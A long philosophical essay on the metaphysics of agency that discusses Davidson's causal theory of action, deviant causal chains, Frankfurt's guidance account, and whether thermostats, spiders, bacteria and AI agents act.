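# The metaphysics of agency: what it is to guide the pursuit of one's goals, and which organisms and machines do it

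## Doing something and having something happen

An agent is an entity with the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity. The metaphysics of agency is the study of what this capacity consists in and which things have it. Adult human beings have it if anything does. Philosophers disagree about whether other animals, plants, single cells, companies and machines have it, partly because the facts are hard to establish and partly because different philosophers mean different things by "acting".

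We ordinarily say that the wind bends a branch, soap cleans a plate and the sun melts butter. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, takes such sentences literally. He holds that to act is to cause a change, so the wind and the soap are agents, and philosophers who reserve the word for human beings are too narrow. He argues that "grind" means the same whether a cook grinds meat or a bird's gizzard grinds seeds, so its meaning cannot include a reference to thought or intention. Hyman seems right about the verbs, but his wide sense of agency doesn't explain the difference between a wind that bends a branch and a bird that lands on it. Agency in this sense is almost everywhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, and philosophers usually want the word for something rarer.

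### The arm that goes up

Philosophers usually illustrate this difference with the example of an arm going up. A woman may raise her arm to stop a bus, or her arm may go up because a doctor lifts it or a muscle goes into spasm. The arm may follow the same path each time, but she does something only when she raises it to stop the bus. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, describes this as the difference between doings and mere happenings. The distinction matters in ordinary life because people ask what a doing was for and expect someone to answer for it, but they don't treat a mere happening, such as a nosebleed, that way.

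In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of raising my arm once we take away the arm's upward movement. In an aside quoted in the British Wittgenstein Society's *Wittgenstein & ‘Friends’ on Action and the Will*, he wondered whether the remainder might be the bodily feeling of the movement. That is a poor candidate, since I also feel my arm move when someone else lifts it.

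Some philosophers think nobody should look for an ingredient that turns a bodily movement into an action. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) explains the problem that arises if the ingredient is an inner act of willing. Willing would then be something the agent does, so we would still have to explain what makes it something she does rather than something that happens in her. Appealing to a second act of will would raise the same question about that act, and so on. This regress is an obstacle for any answer that treats the ingredient as an ordinary action. It is less of a problem for answers that treat the ingredient as a state the agent is in or a feature of how the whole movement unfolds, as most accounts now defended do.

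### Three questions in one example

What makes a movement an action? What makes an entity an agent? What makes an agent a person who governs herself? Writers on agency often shift from one of these questions to another, which matters because the questions have different answers.

The woman is still an agent during the spasm, although the jerk of her arm is not her action. Here "agent" means a kind of being. The word can also mean a role, as when Hyman calls a boxer the agent of the punch he lands and the patient (the one who undergoes the change) of the punch he takes. An account of what it is to play this role on a given occasion does not necessarily explain which beings can play it.

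Something can also be an agent without being a self-governing person. A dog that chases a cyclist is doing something, and may even have reasons for it, but as Ferrero points out, it would be pointless to ask the dog to justify itself. A human who chased the cyclist would owe an explanation. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Here, "full rational autonomy" means the capacity to assess one's own motives and reasons and to govern oneself by the result. "Basic agency" means the least demanding capacity that still counts as guiding the pursuit of one's goals, which some authors call "minimal" or "primitive" agency.

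The cases a philosopher starts with affect what they count as an agent. The encyclopedia describes a "standard conception" that starts with people's intentional actions and holds that a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that this starting point makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. *Why people are atypical agents* makes the more radical proposal that simple systems that pursue goals under feedback, such as insects, are the model cases, and that people count as agents only by extension, much as countries and corporations do. A bacterium will therefore seem a doubtful case to someone who starts with people, but not to someone who starts with insects.

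The word "intentional" is also ambiguous. Ferrero distinguishes a weak sense, which means little more than directed at a goal, from a strong sense, which involves planning, knowing what one is doing and being ready to give reasons. A dog's chase is intentional in the weak sense but probably not in the strong one.

### Events, agents and acts of will

Philosophers have answered the question about movements within three frameworks. On the event-causal view, states and events in the woman make her arm go up. These may be her desire to stop the bus and her belief that a raised arm will stop it, or they may include an intention, a mental state of being settled on doing something, which starts and guides the action. The standard theory, which Donald Davidson gave its classic form in the 1960s, belongs to this framework. On the agent-causal view, the cause is the woman herself, a persisting thing,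 and her role can't be reduced to that of events inside her. On the volitionist view, the source is an act of will, or volition, which has no cause and is an action by its own nature.

Most philosophers of action work in the event-causal framework, largely because it requires no kind of causation that isn't found in the rest of nature. The agent-causal view has trouble explaining when an action occurs. The woman stood at the stop for ten minutes, so her mere existence cannot explain why her arm rose at 8:14 and not at 8:10, and once defenders of the view add that she saw the bus at 8:14, they are citing an event. Volitionists can halt the regress of willings, since on their view a volition needs no further volition to make it an action. But this leaves unexplained what makes something an action, and if volitions take place in the brain, the view also requires uncaused brain events. Some critics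 of the event-causal view complain that it describes a series of happenings and leaves out the woman herself. Frankfurt later objected that it also leaves out her guidance of the movement while it is under way, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* list several defenders who think it can account for that guidance.

Philosophers usually take beliefs, desires and intentions to be representations, which are internal states that stand for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. For example, the woman's belief that the number 9 is coming is wrong if it is the number 6. If acting requires such states, many simple organisms do not act. That is a reason to see how far we can describe the pursuit of a goal without mentioning minds.

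### Goals and feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic attempt. It grew out of wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between how things are and a target.

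A goal here is a state that a system's behaviour tends to bring about or maintain, and relative to which the behaviour can fail. Feedback corrects behaviour using the measured gap between the present state and the goal state. Engineers call it negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. For example, when a homing torpedo drifts to the left of a ship, the signal from the ship turns it to the right. A clock does not use feedback in this way. Its maker had a purpose and its hands move regularly, but their movement is not directed towards any final condition.

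Rosenblueth and his co-authors argued that a person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose and does not command particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. An experimenter who stimulates the motor region of the brain with an electrode can produce the contractions without the purpose. As when the doctor lifts the arm, the movement results from outside interference, although here the interference is in the brain. This suggests that where a movement starts matters less than what it is organised around. Their definition has a problem, however. They held that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback, yet they also described a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it once it has begun. The strike plainly has a goal, but any guidance it gets must come before it begins.

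Feedback helps with a worry that Ferrero raises about goals. Many physical systems return to an equilibrium after a disturbance, and an observer might credit them with the goal of being there. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after every push, but it does so without feedback, since nothing in it measures its distance from the bottom or adjusts an output in response.

### A thermostat at 20 degrees

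A household thermostat measures the temperature of a room and adjusts the heating. One set to 20 degrees might switch the heating on when the room falls below 19.5 and off when it rises above 20.5, and leave the heating as it was in between. Suppose the room loses one degree an hour to the street, and the heater, when on, adds three. With the heating off, the room takes an hour to cool from 20.5 to 19.5. The heating then comes on and warms the room by a net two degrees an hour, so the room is back at 20.5 half an hour later. The heater therefore runs for 30 minutes in every 90.

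Now someone opens a window, and the heat loss doubles to two degrees an hour. The room cools from 20.5 to 19.5 degrees in half an hour and takes an hour to warm up again, so the heater runs for 60 minutes in every 90. The room stays between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, as before.

While the window is shut, a timer that runs the heater for 30 minutes in every 90 would keep the room at the same temperatures as the thermostat does. With the window open, the room loses three degrees every 90 minutes and the timer restores only one and a half, so the room soon gets cold. The thermostat compensates for the open window, and would do the same for a hard frost or, by leaving the heating off, for a crowd of warm guests. But it can fail too, because if the room loses four degrees an hour, the temperature drops even with the heater always on.

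Like a thermostat, a creature that keeps itself warm or finds its way round a fallen log responds differently to different disturbances and tends to reach the same result. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett uses the thermostat to show the basic structure of explanation by belief and desire. The thermostat "wants" the room warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, and closes the switch. Bennett keeps "wants" and "thinks" in quotation marks, as most people would.

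Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that the thermostat merely reacts, with no inner workings that let it weigh one course of action against another. They sort systems into three classes. In Class I, the output depends only on the present input. In Class II, it also depends on past inputs, which are combined by a fixed rule. In Class III, the rule changes with what the system has done. Leaving out noise, the output of a Class III system at time t is R(t) = T(t)[I(t)], where I is the input and T is the rule, and the next rule, T(t+1), depends on both T(t) and R(t). They propose that only Class III systems can be agents.

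Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary thermostat in Class I. The one described above belongs more naturally in Class II, since at exactly 20 degrees its heating may be on or off depending on which limit the room last crossed. In either class, the thermostat's rule never changes. But Kagan and colleagues accept that a changing rule is not enough for agency. Their worked example of Class III is an electrical component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity, and few people would call that an agent either.

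*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, offers a different diagnosis, based on whether a system would adapt if its actions came to have different effects. If an electrician mistakenly wired the thermostat to a cooling unit, it would switch the unit on at 19.4 degrees and leave it on as the room got colder. A person at the controls who knew of the mistake would turn the unit off. The thermostat alone fails the test, so on this account it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooling unit. This fits the common intuition that any goal the device has comes from the people who made it.

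Others doubt that there is a fact here to diagnose. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case. The mechanical description "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal-based description "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. For a falling stone, the mechanical description is clearly better. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20 degrees can be read as having the goal of setting 20 degrees, so an observer needs some extra principle to say which goals are meaningful. The paper regards the choice of principle as arbitrary. Kagan and colleagues reply that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

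The open window example gives some reason to side partly with the reply, because the thermostat doubles its heating time and the timer does not, whatever principle an observer has adopted. But the example does not show whether this doubling amounts to pursuing a goal in the sense that interests philosophers of agency.

### Five harder cases

Thermostats are too simple to separate the main accounts of agency, since they don't count as agents on most of them. The accounts differ more over other systems. A bacterium regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and keeps itself alive, which no thermostat does, but it may represent nothing. A spider crossing a floor coordinates eight legs, and it is far more natural to say that the spider moves them than that it has formed an intention. A rat at a fork in a maze uses learning and memory, and can perhaps hold back one response in favour of another.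 A learning program acquires its behaviour through rewards that engineers chose, and its rule may stop changing when training ends. A language-model agent, a language model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks over many steps, can produce a fluent statement of what it is trying to do, but we can't tell from this alone whether anything the statement describes is steering its behaviour.

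## Agency as movement caused by reasons and intentions

People do many things unintentionally, and any account that explains action through intention has to cover them. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), and Donald Davidson found a way to do this. In one of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, counts this as one action with four descriptions. The action was intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under the description "alerting the burglar". It is his action under every description because, on this account, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one.

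This rule works well for accidents and mistakes. If I empty my cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, I spill the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still something I do. If you jog my hand and the coffee lands in the same place, I have not acted. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose, but misreading is an action because the person was trying to read. If a naval officer presses a button to summon a steward with tea, and the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, he has sunk the *Bismarck*, but he would not have done so if a wave had thrown him against the button.

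Some philosophers, following Alvin Goldman, count four actions in the burglar example and say that the intentional ones generate the unintentional one. Davidson argued that there is only one. A queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear has nothing left to do once she has moved her hand, although the king may take hours to die. Her killing him is therefore the movement of her hand, described by what it caused. Davidson concluded that all our actions, apart from mental ones such as deciding, are movements of our bodies, and "the rest is up to nature". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now think that how we count actions makes little difference to other questions.

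### Why a reason has to be a cause

The rule leaves "intentional" unexplained. Davidson explained in a 1963 paper that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. The reason consists of a "pro attitude", such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The woman at the bus stop wants to stop the bus and believes that raising her arm will stop it.

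Many philosophers of the time would have accepted this much, but *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that they were convinced reasons could not be causes. Under Wittgenstein's influence, they thought that a reason explains an action by showing its point. For example, when we see a driver's arm come out of a car window, the movement makes sense once we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons show the point of an action, but he thought this could not be the whole explanation.

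To see why, suppose that the woman also has a stiff shoulder and knows that stretching it will help. She now has two reasons to raise her arm, and either would make sense of the movement. Yet she may have raised it only because she wanted the bus. Justification can't explain this difference, because her desire to ease her shoulder would justify the movement too. Davidson answers that the desire for the bus, together with the matching belief, caused her arm to go up and the other desire did not. I think this is the best argument for the standard theory. It relies on there being no better answer, as Davidson more or less admitted, and philosophers now call the demand for one "Davidson's Challenge".

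The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes one reply, which appeals to what the person would have done in other circumstances. On this view, the woman raised her arm for the sake of the bus because she would not have raised it if no bus had been coming, and would have raised it even if her shoulder had been healthy. But if no bus had been coming, she might have started thinking about her shoulder and raised her arm to stretch it. She would then have raised her arm anyway, even though she actually raised it for the bus. A defender can make the conditions more elaborate, but must then say what makes them true, and a causal process is the obvious candidate.

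Davidson also answered arguments that reasons are not the kind of thing that can be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that wanting or intending to signal a turn can't cause someone to signal intentionally because nobody can do so without wanting or intending to. But sunburn, by definition, comes from the sun, and the sun still causes it. Other critics objected that causes fall under laws and that we know of no strict law connecting desires with actions. Davidson replied that we can see that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts when a blow will break a window. If a hurricane reported in Tuesday's paper causes a catastrophe reported in Wednesday's, there must be laws covering what happened, but they won't be about newspapers and probably won't be about hurricanes either. Similarly, the laws covering an action may belong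 to physics or neurology.

Melden also worried that a person whose desires cause her movements is the helpless victim of what goes on in her. Davidson thought this confused two kinds of cause. A shove from behind makes someone a victim, but her own reasons do not, because they are states of hers that make sense of the movement. J. David Velleman later made a related complaint that the theory leaves the agent out of the most fully human actions.

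### From desires to intentions

In 1963 Davidson thought that desires and beliefs were enough to explain intentional action. He held that a phrase like "the intention of pleasing his mother" only redescribes what a person does in terms of his reasons, and doesn't name a state he is in. By 1978 Davidson had changed his mind. Someone can intend to build a squirrel house without ever doing anything about it, so in that case the intention can't be an aspect of anything the person does. If such states exist, it would be strange if they played no part when people do act. A person who is writing the word "action" and has written only the "a" has much the same attitude to the remaining letters as she had to the whole word before she started.

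Michael Bratman argued that the theory also needs intentions because desires don't settle what a person will do. For years I may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, but I set off for the dentist only when I intend to go. Intentions also let people make plans and stick to them, which is hard to explain by changing desires alone. Alfred Mele and most other defenders of the theory now agree that intentions are states in their own right. In the usual version, a desire and a belief together cause an intention, which causes the movement.

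Bratman allows that beliefs and desires alone, without an intention, can sometimes determine what an agent intentionally does, even if the agent cannot form intentions at all (*Philosophical Theories of Action*, Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science). So an animal that never plans might still act on what it wants and believes.

### The nephew and the climber

Mental states can cause the right result in the wrong way, however many of them the theory includes. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains, and two examples have shaped the debate.

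Roderick Chisholm described a nephew who intends to kill his uncle for an inheritance. While driving to his uncle's house, the nephew accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His intention helped cause the death, because it led him to drive down that road, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. In the version most often used now, he forms the intention to let go. The thought of what he is about to do unnerves him so much that his hands open, and the other man falls.

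The climber is a more serious problem for the theory than the nephew, who was at least performing an action when he drove. The climber did nothing, because his hands opened as they might have in a seizure. But his desire, belief and intention all favoured letting go, and they caused his hands to open. Unless we add something, the theory counts a mere happening as an action, though it was meant to tell the two apart. Its defenders therefore say that the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way". If that only means "in the way they do when somebody acts", it explains nothing. The defenders have to describe the right way without relying on the idea of an agent who is in control.

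Most philosophers respond to the nephew's case by holding that an outcome is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent planned. The nephew's plan did not include a road accident. The same condition covers a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, in which a gunman misses his victim by a mile but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The word "roughly" is vague, so some cases are hard to judge. A gunman who aims at the heart and hits the head has surely killed intentionally, but it is less clear whether he has if his bullet hits the victim after bouncing off a lamp post. I don't think this vagueness is a serious problem, because our ordinary judgements are uncertain in the same cases.

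Appealing to the plan doesn't solve the climber's case, because he planned to let go simply by opening his hands. The plan had no intermediate steps for events to depart from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several proposals for cases like his, but no standard solution.

Myles Brand and Mele require the intention to be the proximate cause of the movement, with nothing in between. In the climber's case, an attack of nerves comes between the two. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between intention and movement in every ordinary action too, so we need to know why they are allowed and the attack of nerves is not. A defender may reply, perhaps rightly, that the signals are already part of the action, but this assumes that we can already tell which bodily events belong to an action.

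Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop think the climber lacks sensitivity. When someone lets go of a rope on purpose, the details of the movement depend on what exactly she intends and notices. She opens her fingers wider if the rope is sticky, and she stops if she sees that a safety latch still holds the rope to her harness. The climber's hands would have opened the same way whatever these details were. This seems to me the best proposal, because it identifies something that is really missing in the climber's case and would also be missing from a spasm.

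This sensitivity can't always take the form of correction along the way, since a snake's strike is too fast to adjust once it has begun. It may be enough that a different aim would have produced a different strike. A harder case is a neurologist who reads the climber's intentions from a scanner and stimulates the climber's muscles to match them, finger by finger. The movements are fully sensitive to the climber's intentions, but it is doubtful whether he makes them. We could require the sensitivity to come from the agent's own workings, but then we would have to explain why the neurologist's equipment doesn't count as part of them when an artificial nerve presumably would.

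Markus Schlosser proposes that an intention must cause the movement in virtue of its content, that is, what the person intends to do. This needs refining, because the climber's intention loosened his grip precisely because its content horrified him. The content doesn't explain why his movement matched it, since an equally horrifying intention to do something else might also have loosened his grip. Wayne Wu suggests that intentions guide action by directing attention, and that deviant chains break this link. Others appeal to motor representations, the detailed instructions that the brain uses to control a movement. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* argues that current causal accounts of this kind fail, and suggests that intentions bias our actions without directly causing them.

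Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. Goldman left the job to science, and Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's pessimism as a valuable insight. Davidson rightly thought the theory was still worth having, since it shows that intentional action requires no mysterious acts of will in addition to attitudes, movements and causes. But the theory gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally, and the climber, who does not act intentionally, meets all the conditions we can state. Frankfurt took such cases to support his objection that the theory leaves out guidance.

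### Which beings have reasons

On the standard theory, a being is an agent if its beliefs, desires and intentions can cause the right movements in the right way. Which beings are agents therefore depends on which have beliefs and desires. Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which excludes human infants and all nonhuman animals.

Roskies's *Davidson on Believers* sets out Davidson's main argument. A creature that has desires, intentions or similar attitudes must have beliefs. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of a belief, because believing something involves grasping that one could be wrong. Only a creature with language can have that concept, because Davidson thinks we get the idea of an objective world by talking with others about things we share. On this argument, a dog that barks up a tree after a cat doesn't believe that the cat is there.

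Roskies objects that no single meaning of "the concept of a belief" makes all the steps in the argument true. It could mean the ability to understand that somebody else is mistaken. On the usual tests, children acquire this ability at about four, but children of two and three plainly want and believe things, and say so. Some newer experiments suggest that infants have the ability before they can talk, in which case it doesn't depend on language.

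Suppose instead that the concept requires only a sense that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson treated the capacity for surprise as the sign of this. In experiments Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-old infants watched two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer at one toy than at two. Roskies takes this as evidence of surprise without language. Davidson could answer that the infants registered a mismatch without thinking that they had been wrong, and the looking times can't rule this out. But the more thought he requires for surprise, the less plausible it is that every believer must be capable of it. I think his argument fails for this reason, whatever the infants were thinking.

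The main alternative is to attribute beliefs and desires wherever they best explain what a creature does. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, among others, defend this approach for animals. On this approach, the rat in the maze can count as an agent if we can't explain its choices without supposing that it wants food and expects to find it on the left. The bacterium probably doesn't count. The cases in between are hard to settle because, as Kim Sterelny has argued, a simple drive sometimes explains behaviour as well as a desire does, and a drive need not represent anything. Anscombe and Davidson also required an agent to be able to combine its beliefs and desires to draw a practical conclusion. For machines, the corresponding question is whether they have internal states that really represent things.

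### A theory of one kind of agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends reading the standard theory modestly, as a theory only of intentional agency and of the unintentional doings that depend on it, such as alerting the burglar. On this reading, there may be simpler kinds of agency that need no mental representations, and finding a bacterium that acts would not refute the theory. If the theory instead covers every kind of agency, then bacteria and spiders never act if they have no beliefs or desires.

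The modest reading is easier to defend, but it leaves Anscombe and Davidson's rule unable to explain in general what makes an event an action, which was the rule's purpose. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley contrasts a squirrel that jumps off a tree with one that somebody pushes. If squirrels lack beliefs and desires, the jump is not intentional under any description, but it still differs from the fall in much the way that raising an arm differs from a spasm. Kelley proposes that an action is a movement that the mover controls, and that causation by beliefs and desires is only one form of control.

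## Agency as guidance of movement while it happens

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued against the standard theory's focus on what comes before a movement. He thought that whether a movement is an action depends on the agent's relation to it while it is happening. On his view, an action is behaviour whose course an agent guides. A squirrel that jumps off a tree guides its take-off, unlike one that somebody pushes. The climber's loosening of his grip was not an action, whatever he had been thinking a moment earlier, because he did not guide his hands as they opened.

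### Before the movement and during it

*Frankfurt’s Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, a set of lecture slides, quotes his objections to these theories. One was the problem of deviant causal chains. Frankfurt thought it was easy, whatever prior causes a philosopher lists, to describe a case in which they produce a mere bodily movement rather than an action.

Frankfurt also appealed to the way people know what they are doing. If actions and mere happenings differ only in their histories, nothing going on while the woman's arm rises makes the rising an action. To know that she is raising it, she would have to know how the movement came about, which she could not learn from awareness of what is happening now. Finally, he held that a person who is acting is "in touch with the movements of his body" in a way that someone whose arm jerks is not. If only earlier causes made a movement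 an action, the woman could lose all connection with her arm at the moment it starts to rise and still be raising it.

Defenders of the standard theory can reply that an intention can keep working after the movement begins. In the slides' example, an intention to swim the Channel keeps the swimmer going, and if she drops it she climbs aboard the boat. Bishop, Mele and others now say that intentions sustain and monitor behaviour as well as starting it. This answers much of Frankfurt's objection, because a woman who is aware of an intention still at work is aware of something happening now and has not lost touch with her arm. But defenders who reply this way accept that what happens during the movement matters, and they still have to explain what the connection consists in.

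### The driver who does nothing

Frankfurt began with what makes behaviour purposive, whoever or whatever guides it. Something must be ready to correct the behaviour if outside forces push it off course, and whatever explains the deviation must not also explain the correction. When a cyclist rides in a crosswind, the wind explains why she drifts towards the kerb but not why she steers back. A stream that flows round a boulder and returns to its bed fails the second condition, because gravity and the shape of the ground explain both the detour and the return.

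On Frankfurt's account, an agent can guide a movement without ever adjusting it. He imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver likes the speed and direction, so he leaves the controls alone. Frankfurt says that the driver is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so fairly effectively. Similarly, a movement of the body can be guided even if the mechanisms that would correct it never need to make a correction.

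Treating guidance as a kind of readiness avoids circularity. If guiding a movement were another thing the agent did, we would have to ask what made the guiding an action, and the regress that troubled acts of will would start again. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) makes this point and calls guidance a passive form of control.

Readiness to intervene fits slow movements better than fast ones. A snake can't correct its strike once the strike has begun. Perhaps the strike still counts as the snake's action because it is part of a longer stretch of behaviour that the snake does guide, which includes taking aim and recoiling. But then a movement can be an action even if the agent has no power over it while it happens, which is close to what Frankfurt set out to deny.

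### A spider on strings

Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings that he has tied to them. The legs may follow the same pattern in both cases, but only the walking spider moves its legs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such purposeful animal behaviour a low-level type of active doing. Frankfurt used the example against the view that intention is the mark of action, and the University of Warwick's *Lecture 11* (2020) sets out his argument in steps:

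1. Some of a spider's movements are things it does, and others merely happen to it.
2. Human movements divide in the same way.
3. Spiders neither form intentions nor deliberate.
4. So intention cannot be what makes the difference in spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So intention cannot be what makes the difference in humans either (from 2 and 4).

Frankfurt drew a general moral, which *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* quotes. No account of action may rely on "concepts which are inapplicable to spiders".

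The contrast with a spider moved by strings doesn't by itself show that spiders act, because a clockwork toy that walks also differs from one that a child drags along, and few people would say that the toy acts. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* has a better contrast, between a jumping spider walking towards its prey and its legs contracting when it touches something toxic. Both movements come from inside the spider, but it seems to guide only the walk. Nothing in the clockwork toy corresponds to this difference.

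It is less certain that spiders have no intentions. *Lecture 12*, from the same Warwick course, asks whether we are sure of this, and what some spiders can do in experiments gives us reason to doubt it. Frankfurt could switch to a simpler animal, such as a worm, which we can be surer has no intentions. However, the simpler the animal, the less sure we can be that it acts.

Davidson's defenders have the most reason to deny that the contrast is the same in spiders and humans. On the modest reading of the standard theory, intention distinguishes one kind of human action, and something simpler may distinguish the spider's walk. But people also do things without any obvious intention, such as the absent-minded, instinctive and impulsive actions Kent Bach pointed to. Someone who shifts in her chair while absorbed in a novel moves herself much as an animal might. Such cases make it more plausible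 that the same contrast applies to spiders and humans.

Even so, the last step is too strong. Flying differs from falling in the same way for bats and birds, although a bat's wing is made of skin and a bird's of feathers. Guidance might likewise be one thing that different creatures achieve by different means, with intention as the usual human means. The spider argument counts against the claim that all action requires intention, but it is compatible with intentions guiding most of what adult humans do.

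### Guidance without intentions to match

Di Nucci argues that guidance does not depend on mental causes of the kind Davidson required, even in humans. He thinks deviant cases trouble us because the agent lacks control, and that a more detailed intention never supplies that control. Suppose Ian shoots at Jen and intends the bullet to follow a precise path. An invisible superhero grabs the bullet halfway and steers it along exactly that path. Jen dies just as Ian planned, but Di Nucci says the superhero killed her, not Ian.

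Mele defended mental causes by arguing that the coasting driver has them. He argued that the driver can't be satisfied with the car's speed unless he wants or intends something about it, and that normally he would not have coasted if he had not wanted to. Di Nucci answers that the driver may have an intention to coast but doesn't need one. He may intend only to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting does not get in the way. That would not satisfy Davidson, who required a belief about the action under the description that makes it intentional, because the driver's belief that driving will get him home is not about coasting.

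Di Nucci also borrows an argument from Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who fails to save a drowning child. Sartorio holds that he stays on the bank because he never forms an intention to jump in, not because he forms an intention to stay out. If coasting is an omission too, the best explanation of it may be that the driver lacks some intention.

Di Nucci is right that the driver needs no intention to coast. But he allows that the driver may need an intention to get home in order to intervene, and this matters more than he suggests, because if the driver had no aim, nothing the car did would count as going wrong and the driver would have nothing to be ready for. Di Nucci does not deny that intentions may play some causal role in action. His argument therefore removes the need for an intention that matches each action, but not for some state that sets a goal.

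Readiness to intervene also seems too weak to make a movement one's own. Di Nucci considers a version of the shooting in which Ian's aim is good, so the superhero is ready to correct the bullet but never has to. He suggests that both Ian and the superhero may then have guidance, and that both kill Jen intentionally. But a driving instructor with her own set of controls is ready to correct everything her pupil does, and in a faultless lesson the pupil still does all the driving.

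Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, sees a conflict between the guidance view and Frankfurt's best-known example. In 1969 Frankfurt described a man who does something for his own reasons while a hidden controller, who never has to step in, waits to force him if he wavers. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that the example works only if Frankfurt's later account of action is wrong. The controller would block any attempt to change course, so it is doubtful whether the man is in a position to intervene effectively. One could keep both views by replying that the man still has the capacity to correct his behaviour even though the controller would stop him from using it, just as a vase packed in straw is still fragile.

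Lieke Asma finds existing theories that use guidance to explain passive, automatic and habitual actions without mental causes unsatisfactory. She recommends a different idea of Frankfurt's, that actions and mere movements differ inherently. The coasting car shows why this idea is hard to combine with guidance. A car with a watchful driver and a car with a sleeping one can roll down the same hill in exactly the same way, but only the watchful driver would respond if a sheep wandered into the road. If this difference is what makes a movement an action, it doesn't lie in the movement itself, and Frankfurt made the same objection to defining action by its prior causes.

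Asma thinks Anscombe takes the inherent difference seriously. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and the answer gives the agent's reason. This account suits habits well, because a woman who locks her door without thinking can still say what she is doing and why. It is harder to see how the account would help with the spider.

### Whose guidance?

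A person sitting in a cold room starts to shiver, and a little later she fetches a jumper. Both responses compensate for the cold, and both start inside her, but only fetching the jumper is something she does. Frankfurt's own example of a response like shivering is the pupil of the eye, which widens when the light fades. The widening is purposive, but the person does not guide it. In a passage that *Explicating agency* quotes, he says that a theory of action must explain both what guided behaviour is and when the guidance belongs to the agent rather than to "some local process" in the agent's body.

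This problem affects the standard theory as much as Frankfurt's. Once its defenders say that an intention guides movement through a feedback mechanism, they need to say which mechanisms count, because thermostats and the endocrine system use feedback too. Bishop requires the mechanism to be connected to the agent's "central" states. Buehler (2021) objects in *Agential capacities* that Bishop never explains what makes a state central.

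Velleman proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the role of the agent. On this view, spiders could not act, and much of what people do without reflecting would not count as action. Jennifer Hornsby, Helen Steward and Hyman instead treat the capacity to act as a basic power of the whole individual. Buehler objects that this makes the guidance the individual's own only by stipulation, and leaves the power unconnected to what psychologists know about perception and movement. He takes from Tyler Burge the idea that action involves coordination across the whole organism, and looks for what produces that coordination.

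### The birder and the executive system

Buehler claims that in human beings the executive system constitutes the capacity to guide. This psychological system allocates attention and memory, inhibits responses and switches between tasks. He argues for the claim in the case of visual attention, which psychologists understand well.

His main example is a birder searching the trees for a robin. She keeps a rough image of the bird in mind, stands still and moves her attention from branch to branch. A bright flash captures her attention whether she likes it or not. She guides the search but not her response to the flash. What is the difference?

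Psychologists explain both kinds of shift with a priority map, which represents the scene and gives each location a value. Attention moves to the location with the highest value. According to *Agential capacities*, two systems provide input to the map. The exogenous system responds to things that stand out, such as the flash, and shifts attention in about 120 milliseconds, largely regardless of the person's goals. The endogenous system uses goals, expectations and memories, and takes about 300 milliseconds.

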